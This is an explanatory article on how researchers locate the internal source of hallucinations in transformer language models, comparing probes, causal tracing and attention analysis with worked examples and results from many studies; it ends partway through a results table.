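# Locating the source of hallucinations in transformer models: probing, causal tracing and attention analysis compared

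## What does it mean to locate a factual error inside a transformer?

In language model research, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the text given to the model. Most large language models today are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Anyone with a model's weights can inspect the numbers inside those layers, so researchers try to trace a wrong answer to some part of the network. They use probing to find places from which an observer can read the error, causal tracing to find internal states whose replacement changes the answer, and attention analysis to find which parts of the text the model drew on. Because each method defines the error's location differently, they may point to different parts of the network.

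### Kinds of error

A *factual hallucination* is false about the world. A *contextual hallucination* contradicts, or finds no support in, the text the model was given, such as an article to summarise. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses "contextual hallucination" for cases where the input contains the correct facts and the output is still wrong. An output can easily be one kind of hallucination without being the other. Suppose a user pastes in a hoax article reporting that Seattle's Space Needle has moved to Portland, and asks where the tower stands according to the article. The answer "Portland" is faithful to the article but false about the world, while "Seattle" is true about the world but a contextual hallucination.

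The field has not settled on its terms. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the pair "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination, while others use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", whose meanings have also shifted. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the benchmark HalluLens redefined an extrinsic hallucination as a response unsupported by the training data the model should have seen, which is a different test from whether the response is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the factuality–faithfulness split confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The objection is fair, and it is safest to use "factual" and "contextual" only for the standard, since the source is what the search inside the model is supposed to find.

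Some wrong answers are also less stable than others. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They distinguish this from consistent errors caused by wrong training data. If the same prompt yields "Seattle" on one run and "Portland" on the next, the hidden states before the answer are identical in both runs, and only the random draw of the next word differs. The network's probabilities are poor in that case, but there is no state to locate that is present only in the wrong run.

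Locating an error in the model also differs from marking the false words in its text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) train a separate, small model to score each token of a finished answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hallucinated. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, their smallest detector reached 64 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed tokens and false alarms, against 10 for the same model before training. Such a detector could highlight "Portland" in a sentence about the Space Needle, but it would do the same if a person had typed the sentence, because it doesn't examine the network that generated the text.

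### One prompt through the network

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a slightly shortened version of one that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use. A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the eight words can count as one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This is the token's *hidden state* at layer 0. Each layer then adds two contributions to it:

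$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward part, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron). The hidden state is thus a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describes how information stays in that sum once a layer adds it, unless a later layer actively deletes it.

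GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues ran their main experiment, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The eight-token prompt produces a grid of 384 hidden states, not counting layer 0. To choose the next word, the model uses only the final-layer state of the last token, "of". It multiplies this state by an output matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the model gets the fact right, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

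The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads*. Leaving out some normalisation, one head computes for token $i$

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)} W$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one, set how much the head takes from the current position and each earlier one, while the learned matrix $W$ determines what information it takes. A head can carry information forward from "Needle" to "of", but not backward. Heads are the only route between positions, so without them the prediction after "of" would depend on the word "of" alone.

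An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers in the middle are its *neurons*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of this as a memory lookup: each neuron detects a pattern in the incoming state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. An MLP at "Needle" could add the information that this landmark stands in Seattle, but only after an attention head had brought over information from "Space", since the state at "Needle" starts with no information about earlier words.

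The transformer's architecture rules out some locations. The states at "The" and "Space" cannot hold anything specific to the Space Needle, because they cannot use the later word "Needle". A classifier might easily read "Seattle" from the final-layer state at "Needle", but that state cannot affect the word predicted after "of", because no later attention head can carry its information there.

### The coordinates of a location

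Meng and colleagues describe a fact's location by module type, layer, and token. A full location for an error might be "the MLP output at layer 15, at the token 'Needle'". Some claims are less specific and name only a layer, while others narrow the location to part of a vector.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the units that such a claim can refer to. From largest to smallest, they include a layer's whole output, the output of its attention part or MLP, and a single head or neuron. Researchers can feasibly test every neuron in turn, even though GPT-2 XL, at the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, has 6,400 in each layer and about 307,000 in total for every token. Testing every group of neurons is much harder, because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups.

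Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for a *direction*, a weighted combination of many numbers in a hidden state, whose strength tracks some property such as "this sentence is positive". To find a direction, researchers need an outside tool, such as a trained classifier, and the direction they find depends partly on that tool and its training examples. "The truth direction in layer 20" therefore names the result of an analysis, whereas "neuron 412 of layer 20" names a part of the model that exists whether or not anyone studies it.

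### Three senses of "where"

With an address system in place, one can still ask three different questions about an error.

- From which states can an observer read that the answer is wrong, or is going to be wrong? This is the question for probing.
- Which states, if someone changes them, change the answer? This is the question for causal tracing.
- To which earlier tokens does the model give weight while it produces the answer? This is the question for attention analysis.

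The answers can be far apart in the network, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model completes the Space Needle prompt with "Portland". At the token "Needle", an MLP around layer 15 adds information that fits any large city in the American Northwest instead of information specific to Seattle. An attention head around layer 30 copies this information to the token "of", and the remaining layers produce "Portland".

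One researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden states of many right and wrong answers. It predicts the mistake best at "of", around layer 40, by which point the network has gathered everything that bears on the answer into one vector. Another researcher replaces the layer-15 state at "Needle" with the corresponding state from a differently worded prompt that the model answers correctly. This changes the output to "Seattle", while the same swap at "is" or "in" has no effect. A third plots attention weights and finds that the heads at "of" give most of their weight to "city", which determines what kind of word must follow.

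The three researchers locate the error at different words, "of", "Needle" and "city", and none of them has made a mistake. The attention plot needs the most careful reading because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, attention weights don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10. "Needle" could therefore supply most of the content that reaches "of" while receiving little of the attention weight.

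### Reading a state

Probing and plotting attention weights are both forms of *observation*, in which the researcher runs the model as usual and records what happens. The *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, is another observational tool and needs no training. It applies the output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Repeating this at every layer gives a ranking of words for each one. In GPT-2, the early rankings are often nonsense, later ones favor words of roughly the right kind, and the final answer frequently appears well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the lens first gives "million". In the Portland case, it might show at which layer "Portland" overtakes "Seattle".

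The logit lens can also miss information that is present. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence that required repeating the word "plasma", the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers, although the network must have carried some trace of it all along. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and notes that different layers may represent the same feature differently. If a word first appears in the logit lens at a late layer, that is therefore weak evidence that it originated there.

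Researchers mostly compare detectors of wrong answers by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in all four pairs with 0.9, in three with 0.6 and in three with 0.4, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and a user must still decide at what score to raise an alarm.

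A detector can have a good AUROC without showing where in the model an error arises. Farquhar and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied, without examining any hidden states. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this method's AUROC was 0.79, against 0.69 for a classifier that used the model's final hidden state.

### Changing a state

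In an *intervention*, the researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence. If a classifier can predict a behaviour from a layer, the behaviour is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it, because an earlier state could influence both. If editing the layer changes the behaviour, researchers can conclude that such edits have an effect on the prompts tested. They cannot conclude that the layer is *the* mechanism, or that the same edit would have corrected a particular wrong answer outside the test.

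The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component to see what the model does without it. Researchers can set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts or its value from another prompt. Zeros and added noise are convenient, but they can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and then the damage is poor evidence of the component's ordinary role. Ferrando and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which later components compensate for the missing one and make it look unimportant.

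Something like this may explain the results of *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a study of a language model that takes sound as input. In 46 of the 73 clips with wrong answers, the wrong concept was already dominant within the early band of layers. Yet skipping any single interior layer lowered accuracy by at most 10 points, while skipping the entry layer lowered it by 65. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the skipping test counted right answers lost, not wrong answers corrected. But the first result alone would suggest that those early layers matter more individually than they did in the skipping test.

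In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared reading states with changing them more directly, using a 12-layer transformer that counts shapes in images. They trained classifiers to read the total count from individual positions, and copied states between images with different counts. In the middle layers, the classifiers read the count poorly from positions that contained shapes, yet copying the state at one of these positions could switch the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the classifiers read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those states no longer changed the answer. The architecture rules out any effect at the very last layer, as it does for "Needle" in the language model, because the image model computes its answer from a separate summary token. The count could be read from the summary token by the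 middle layers, but copying that token's state affected the answer only near the end.

This study used one small vision model and artificial images, and checked the copying on 20 image pairs, so it can't show how common such gaps are in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap from ablation. Removing internal features that both a probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output substantially more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

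## How does a probe show where an error can be read?

Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and token position to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, then test each probe on answers left out of its training. An observer can best read the error at the layers and token positions where the probes score highest.

### From answers to a map

The researcher first asks the model questions with known answers and saves its replies. For most of its datasets, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. The model answered in free text, choosing the most probable token at each step, and the researchers left out refusals.

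The researcher then labels each reply, with $y = 1$ for wrong and $y = 0$ for right. Orgad and colleagues mostly did this by text matching, counting a reply as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. In manual checks, this rule was accurate in almost all cases. It rejected some right answers on one dataset, so they used a language model as the judge there.

The hidden states come from the same run of the model. A 32-layer model produces 640 hidden states for a 20-token reply. In a model with seven billion parameters, each is typically a list of about 4,000 numbers. Replies differ in length, so the tenth token of one has little in common with the tenth token of another. Researchers therefore identify positions by role, such as the last token of the question or the last token of the reply.

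For each combination of layer and position, the researcher fits a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the answer is wrong. If hidden states had only two numbers, and training had produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, then the state $h = (1.2, 0.4)$ would give $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82. Training looks for the weights that minimise

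$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, because without it a probe with 4,000 weights can easily fit chance patterns in a few thousand training examples. Training the probe does not change the language model.

Finally, the researcher computes each probe's AUROC on held-out replies and arranges the scores in a grid by layer and token position. A high score means that the error is readable there, but a low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because the state may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

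### Own answers and supplied answers

In the procedure above, the labels apply to text the model generated. Many studies instead give the model a question with a ready-made answer from a benchmark, and store the hidden states as the model processes them. Each question usually appears with both a true and a false answer, so there are equal numbers of each and a probe can't score well just by detecting which questions are hard.

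With supplied answers, the probe tests whether an observer can tell true text from false text by looking inside a model that is reading it. The false answer may be one the model would never give. Using the model's own answers instead tests whether an observer can tell when this particular model went wrong, which is closer to what is needed to find the source of a hallucination. However, part of the probe's score can then come from the question alone, because the model usually gets certain questions wrong.

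Much of this work goes back to SAPLMA, a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and fed them to OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, read the model's hidden state at the end of each sentence. They trained it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for five of the model's layers. The probe was most accurate at layer 20, where it averaged 71%. When the model was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly, its accuracy was 54%. With Llama 2 7B, a newer model, the probe reached 83% at layer 16.

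Azaria and Mitchell then tested the probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. Accuracy at layer 20 fell to 60%, and layer 28 became the most accurate, at 64%. They had no explanation for why the best layer changed. They report the difference between the layers as statistically significant, but with 245 sentences each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the size of the gap, so the change should be treated with some caution. Part of the drop in accuracy came from the cut-off between "true" and "false", which led the probe to call about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. With a stricter cut-off, chosen using 30% of the sentences, layer 28 reached 71% accuracy on the rest.

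A more recent pilot found a larger difference between supplied answers and a model's own answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, worked mainly with supplied answers, but also examined 817 examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They took the direction in the hidden states that separates true from false supplied answers and used it to score states from the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the first. The test used one model, one dataset and a single direction instead of a full probe, but it suggests that where errors are readable in supplied answers may be a poor guide to where they are readable in a model's own answers.

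Scores on a model's own answers also tend to be lower. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) fitted logistic regressions to the answers of three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The AUROC was between 0.755 and 0.766, although the models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice medical questions, it was only 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.74 for the largest.

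Mrykhin and Malykh's own method inserts a few learned vectors into the input before reading the hidden state, which raised the TriviaQA scores to between 0.79 and 0.87. They also ran one model on answers that another had generated. Whichever model generated the answers, the best detector was typically the one built on the largest model. An error can therefore be read in the hidden states of a model that did not produce it.

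### The exact answer token

Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers more broadly than most studies do. They tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. Their ten datasets covered trivia, film casts, questions that combine several facts, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, gender bias in interpreting pronouns, and the sentiment of film reviews. Two datasets came with a supporting text. They counted every kind of mistake as a hallucination, so their results cover more than factual hallucinations.

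Earlier probes mostly read either the last token of the question or the last token of the reply. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whether the reply is right depends only on "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues call a token an *exact answer token* if changing it would change whether the answer is correct. To find these tokens automatically, they searched the reply for the reference answer. When that failed on open-ended questions, they asked Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out the short answer. They dropped replies from which they couldn't extract a valid answer, because these failures might have revealed which replies were wrong.

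The resulting maps were similar for nearly every model and dataset. The AUROC was high immediately after the question, fell as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again somewhat at the end. Probes on middle and later layers usually did best. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the best probes scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply, and 0.85 at the exact answer. On arithmetic problems, the corresponding scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92.

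The probe reached 0.76 before the model had written a word. At that point, the probe could only pick up how likely the model was to get the question right. Much of what a probe can read about an error is therefore available before the error appears in the text. The model's state at the exact answer adds information about the particular answer given.

The full results for TriviaQA are less uniform than the headline figures. The first three columns of the table show results for probes on hidden states. The last column uses only the lowest probability that the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

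| Model | End of question | Last token of reply | Exact answer | Lowest token probability in exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised its score by 0.14 for Mistral-7b-instruct, but by only 0.01 to 0.05 for the other three models. One possible reason, which Orgad and colleagues do not test, is that the base models wrote shorter replies. For Mistral-7b, confidence measures were almost the same over the whole reply as over the exact answer alone, which would be expected if the reply contained little else.

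The last column shows that, for the two base models, output probabilities detect wrong trivia answers as well as the probe does. In those cases, the probe may be picking up little more than the model's confidence in the words it wrote. On other tasks it clearly finds more. On Winobias, a dataset on gender bias in pronouns, the probe on Mistral-7b reached 0.89, while the lowest token probability reached only 0.58.

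*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives some support for concentrating on answer tokens. It tracks an internal signal over a narrow band of layers in three instruction-tuned models (layers 12 to 18 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 20 to 26 in the Mistral model). The signal is high at answers, entities and numbers but near zero at function words such as "the". Hallucinated tokens produce abnormal spikes more often than other tokens. The signal mainly marks where the model is producing factual content, not whether that content is correct, but it fits the finding that a probe can read more at "Hartford" than at "iconic".

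### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also asked the models each question 30 times, sampling among probable tokens, to see how stable the errors were. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it named more than 20 different people, including the correct author, Frederick Forsyth.

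They then trained probes to recognise these types of behaviour from a single reply. On TriviaQA, the probes were good at identifying questions to which a model gives many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those to which it keeps giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A stable misconception therefore seems harder to identify from the hidden state than a guess.

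In another test, the error probe scored all 30 replies to each question, and the researchers kept the reply it rated most likely to be right. They looked separately at questions where Mistral-7b-instruct gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer on 11% of these questions, while choosing a reply with the probe gave it on 53%. In the Welsh example, the probe rated the one "Blaenavon" reply above the 29 that named Caerleon. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

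The size of this effect depends on the model. On the same type of question, a random choice among the 30 replies was right 15% of the time for Mistral-7b-instruct, and choosing by probe more than tripled that figure. For the base version of Mistral-7b, the probe raised accuracy only from 20% to 27%. For the two Llama models, it roughly doubled accuracy, to 35% and 43%. Over all TriviaQA questions, choosing by probe instead of taking the ordinary reply raised Mistral-7b-instruct from 63% to 71% but lowered base Mistral-7b from 63% to 62%.

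The phrase "encode the correct answer" is also ambiguous. The probe picked out "Blaenavon" by reading the hidden state at that word, in a reply where the model had already written it. This shows that the network's state after the right name differs from its state after the wrong one, but not that "Blaenavon" was present anywhere in the hidden states while the model was writing "Caerleon". To test that, a researcher would have to look for the name itself in the runs where the model answered wrongly.

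### The form of the signal

Lee and colleagues examined what a simple weighted sum responds to when it detects errors in supplied answers. They used three models of seven to eight billion parameters and three datasets, reading the hidden state at the last token each time. They computed the average hidden state for true answers, $\mu_0$, and for false ones, $\mu_1$. The difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the *mean shift*, the direction in which a typical state moves when the answer is false.

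Logistic regression at the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.952, averaged over the nine combinations. Scoring each state only by its position along $\delta$ gave 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed $\delta$ from the states, the AUROC of a logistic regression fell to 0.499. Word count alone gave between 0.51 and 0.61, so length only weakly distinguished false supplied answers from true ones.

At first sight these numbers are puzzling. If nothing is left without $\delta$, why does a probe that uses all dimensions do so much better than $\delta$ alone? A toy case with two numbers per hidden state makes it clear. Let

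$$h = (s + n,\; n)$$

where $s$ is 0 for a true answer and 1 for a false one, and $n$ is noise with an average of zero that differs from answer to answer. Only the first number differs on average between true and false answers, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. A score along $\delta$ equals $s + n$, which the noise blurs. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ give exactly $s$. The second number carries no information about truth by itself, but it lets the probe cancel the noise in the first. Remove the first number, and only noise remains.

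The real hidden states seem to behave similarly. Lee and colleagues tried shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that uses the mean shift but corrects for noise shared across dimensions. It scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

The fall to 0.499 is only weak evidence that the signal is simple, because once the averages for true and false answers coincide, logistic regression fits best with every weight at zero, whatever else the states contain. Stronger evidence is that a neural probe, which could have drawn a curved boundary between true and false, never differed from logistic regression by more than 0.002 in AUROC. On TruthfulQA, the simple probe also improved with model size, from 0.87 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

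Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, disagree that a linear probe is enough. They used long texts written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which another language model with web search had checked the individual names, dates and citations. Their neural probe reached an AUROC of 0.953, against 0.902 for a linear one. However, their results list identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which suggests that one set is a mistake. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the neural probe caught 70% of the hallucinated tokens and the linear one 69%. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different settings, since they used one label for each supplied answer, while Liang and Wang used one for each token of free text. For now, there is little reason to prefer the more complex probe, at least for locating where an error can be read.

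### How picking the best layer inflates the score

Most probing studies report a best layer, and it varies. Lee and colleagues found it between layers 12 and 14 for the Llama model, at 14 or 16 for Mistral, and at 18 for Qwen. Probing near the end of each reply, Mrykhin and Malykh found median best layers of 19 out of 28, 25 out of 36, and 57 out of 64 for three Qwen3 models on the models' own answers. How far such a number can be trusted depends on how the researchers chose it.

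Suppose a researcher tests probes at all 32 layers of a model on the same 80 answers, 40 right and 40 wrong. Suppose also that every layer is equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.75. With so few answers, the measured AUROC at each layer will scatter around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The researcher reports the highest of the 32 scores. If the scatter at each layer were independent, the highest of 32 would on average lie about 2.07 standard deviations above the true value:

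$$0.75 + 2.07 \times 0.055 \approx 0.86$$

The scores of real layers are correlated, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two layers' scores is 0.8, the excess is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8} \approx 0.45$ times what it would be for independent layers, and the expected peak is about 0.80. That is still 0.05 above what the probe will achieve on new answers. The location is more misleading than the score, because the researcher will name one layer as the place where the error is most readable, although all 32 are equal. Searching over token positions as well adds more chances for a lucky result.

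Splitting the data into three sets avoids the inflated score. The researcher fits the probes on a training set, compares layers and positions on a validation set, and then runs only the best-scoring probe on a test set. In the example, that probe's validation score would still be inflated, but its test score would average 0.75 because the test answers had no influence on the choice. When the data contain several answers to one question, the researcher should put them all in the same set. Otherwise the probe may score higher because it was trained on the same question.

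Orgad and colleagues chose the layer for each token position on validation data. Mrykhin and Malykh did the same on TriviaQA, with 10,000 answers for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing. With a test set that large, the standard deviation in the example would drop from 0.055 to about 0.004. When answers are scarce, researchers can use *nested cross-validation*, in which they rotate the test set through the data and choose the layer again each time, using only the remaining answers. Lee and colleagues ran such a check on their datasets of 4,000 to 20,000 examples, and it changed the AUROC by at most 0.010.

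Choosing the layer on a validation set keeps the choice from inflating the test score, but it does not guarantee that the location means anything. In the example with 32 equal layers, one layer would still be selected. A simple check is to repeat the whole procedure with different random splits. If the best layer changes, it is better to report a range. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the five layers that Lee and colleagues selected by cross-validation were 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93. Their data support "around layers 17 to 21" much better than "at layer 18".

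## When does an accurate probe mislead about where an error comes from?

A probe can stay accurate on new answers and still reveal little about where the errors come from. Suppose a probe at layer 18 reaches an AUROC of 0.85. That layer may hold some internal check on the answer. But the probe may instead be detecting questions about obscure people, which are harder, or long replies, if the model's wrong replies run longer than its right ones. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the score alone, so they need further tests.

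### Memorised words

A hidden state usually identifies the words around it, so a flexible probe can memorise which words went with which label. If most training replies containing "Hartford" were right, the probe can do well by recognising "Hartford". Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Their *control task* gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

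To apply the test to errors, a researcher could toss a coin for each answer and label every reply containing that answer "right" or "wrong" based on the result. Suppose a linear probe scores 80% on the real labels and 55% on the coin-toss labels, while a neural probe scores 82% and 76%. The linear probe's selectivity is 25 points and the neural probe's is only 6, so the neural probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Some answers must appear in both the training and test data, because a probe can't predict the coin toss for an answer it never saw in training.

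Even a linear probe can overfit its training data. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes for contextual hallucination on 15,090 responses, using hidden states with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions. Without extra precautions, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Compressing each state to 512 dimensions cut the gap to about 0.01, and a stronger penalty on the weights worked about as well.

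Using simple probes, regularizing them strongly and testing them on unseen questions removes most of this problem, and Lee and colleagues found that a neural probe gained almost nothing over a linear one. But a probe can pass the control task and still respond to the wrong thing. For example, a probe that detects obscure questions would have high selectivity, because obscurity doesn't predict the control task's random labels.

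### Cues in the dataset

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compare probes with predictors that have no access to the model's internals. They asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, and two larger models judged the results. For a four-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without looking inside the network.

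The labels can also make an accurate probe misleading. Villuri and colleagues counted 15.7% of answers as correct when they marked them by keyword overlap, but only 5.5% under their judges' strict standard. Keyword labels depend partly on wording, so a probe that tracks wording will predict them whether or not the answers are true.

The question also contains cues. Before the model had written anything, four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, beat every hidden-state probe that Villuri and colleagues tried. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

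Testing a probe on a different dataset should expose such cues, because they often differ between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their datasets and tested them on the others. The probes transferred between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as recalling facts, but mostly failed on different kinds of task. Much of the successful transfer was no better than output probabilities alone could achieve. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several notions of truthfulness, but the same results would appear if each probe had learned a cue peculiar to its own dataset.

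A more direct approach is to remove the cues from the data. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on true and false sentences, with almost identical results. They then objected that the false sentences were made by random substitution, which produced absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They built a harder set using only false sentences that the model rated about as likely as the true version, or more likely. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the original type of probe fell from 83% to 74% accuracy. On sentences about animals, its accuracy fell from 79% to 58%.

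Servedio and colleagues also tested the models' own answers. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only those that the model answered correctly about half the time, so a probe can't do well merely by recognising hard questions. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer.

Those low scores don't prove that the hidden states lack the information. The probes read the last token of each answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that the exact answer token can be considerably more informative. For at least one model, their probe also performed well at choosing among 30 replies to the same question, which were therefore equal in difficulty.

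In one controlled experiment, a probe clearly picked up more than surface cues. Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters a set of premises and a ready-made conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped. On these, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 when the model had read the premises but only 0.59 when it had not, so the hidden state must have contained some result of comparing the conclusion with the premises. Over all types of false conclusion, however, the probe scored 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, which means most of its success came from the conclusion alone.

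### Recall and self-judgement

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that a probe for correctness may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany correct answers, such as successful recall. A model's hidden states must encode its decision to refuse, because the model itself makes that decision. They need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world.

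Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong, but it has drawn on a strong association between Obama and Chicago that would give the right answer to other questions. If it says that the unknown "Brenda Johnston" was born in "Portland", the answer may depend little on her name.

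To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They called an error an *associated hallucination* if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. On 12,293 prompts, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

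They then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC on test sets of 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, averaged over five random splits. The first three detectors use the model's internals, and the last two use the answer's probability and the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
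|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
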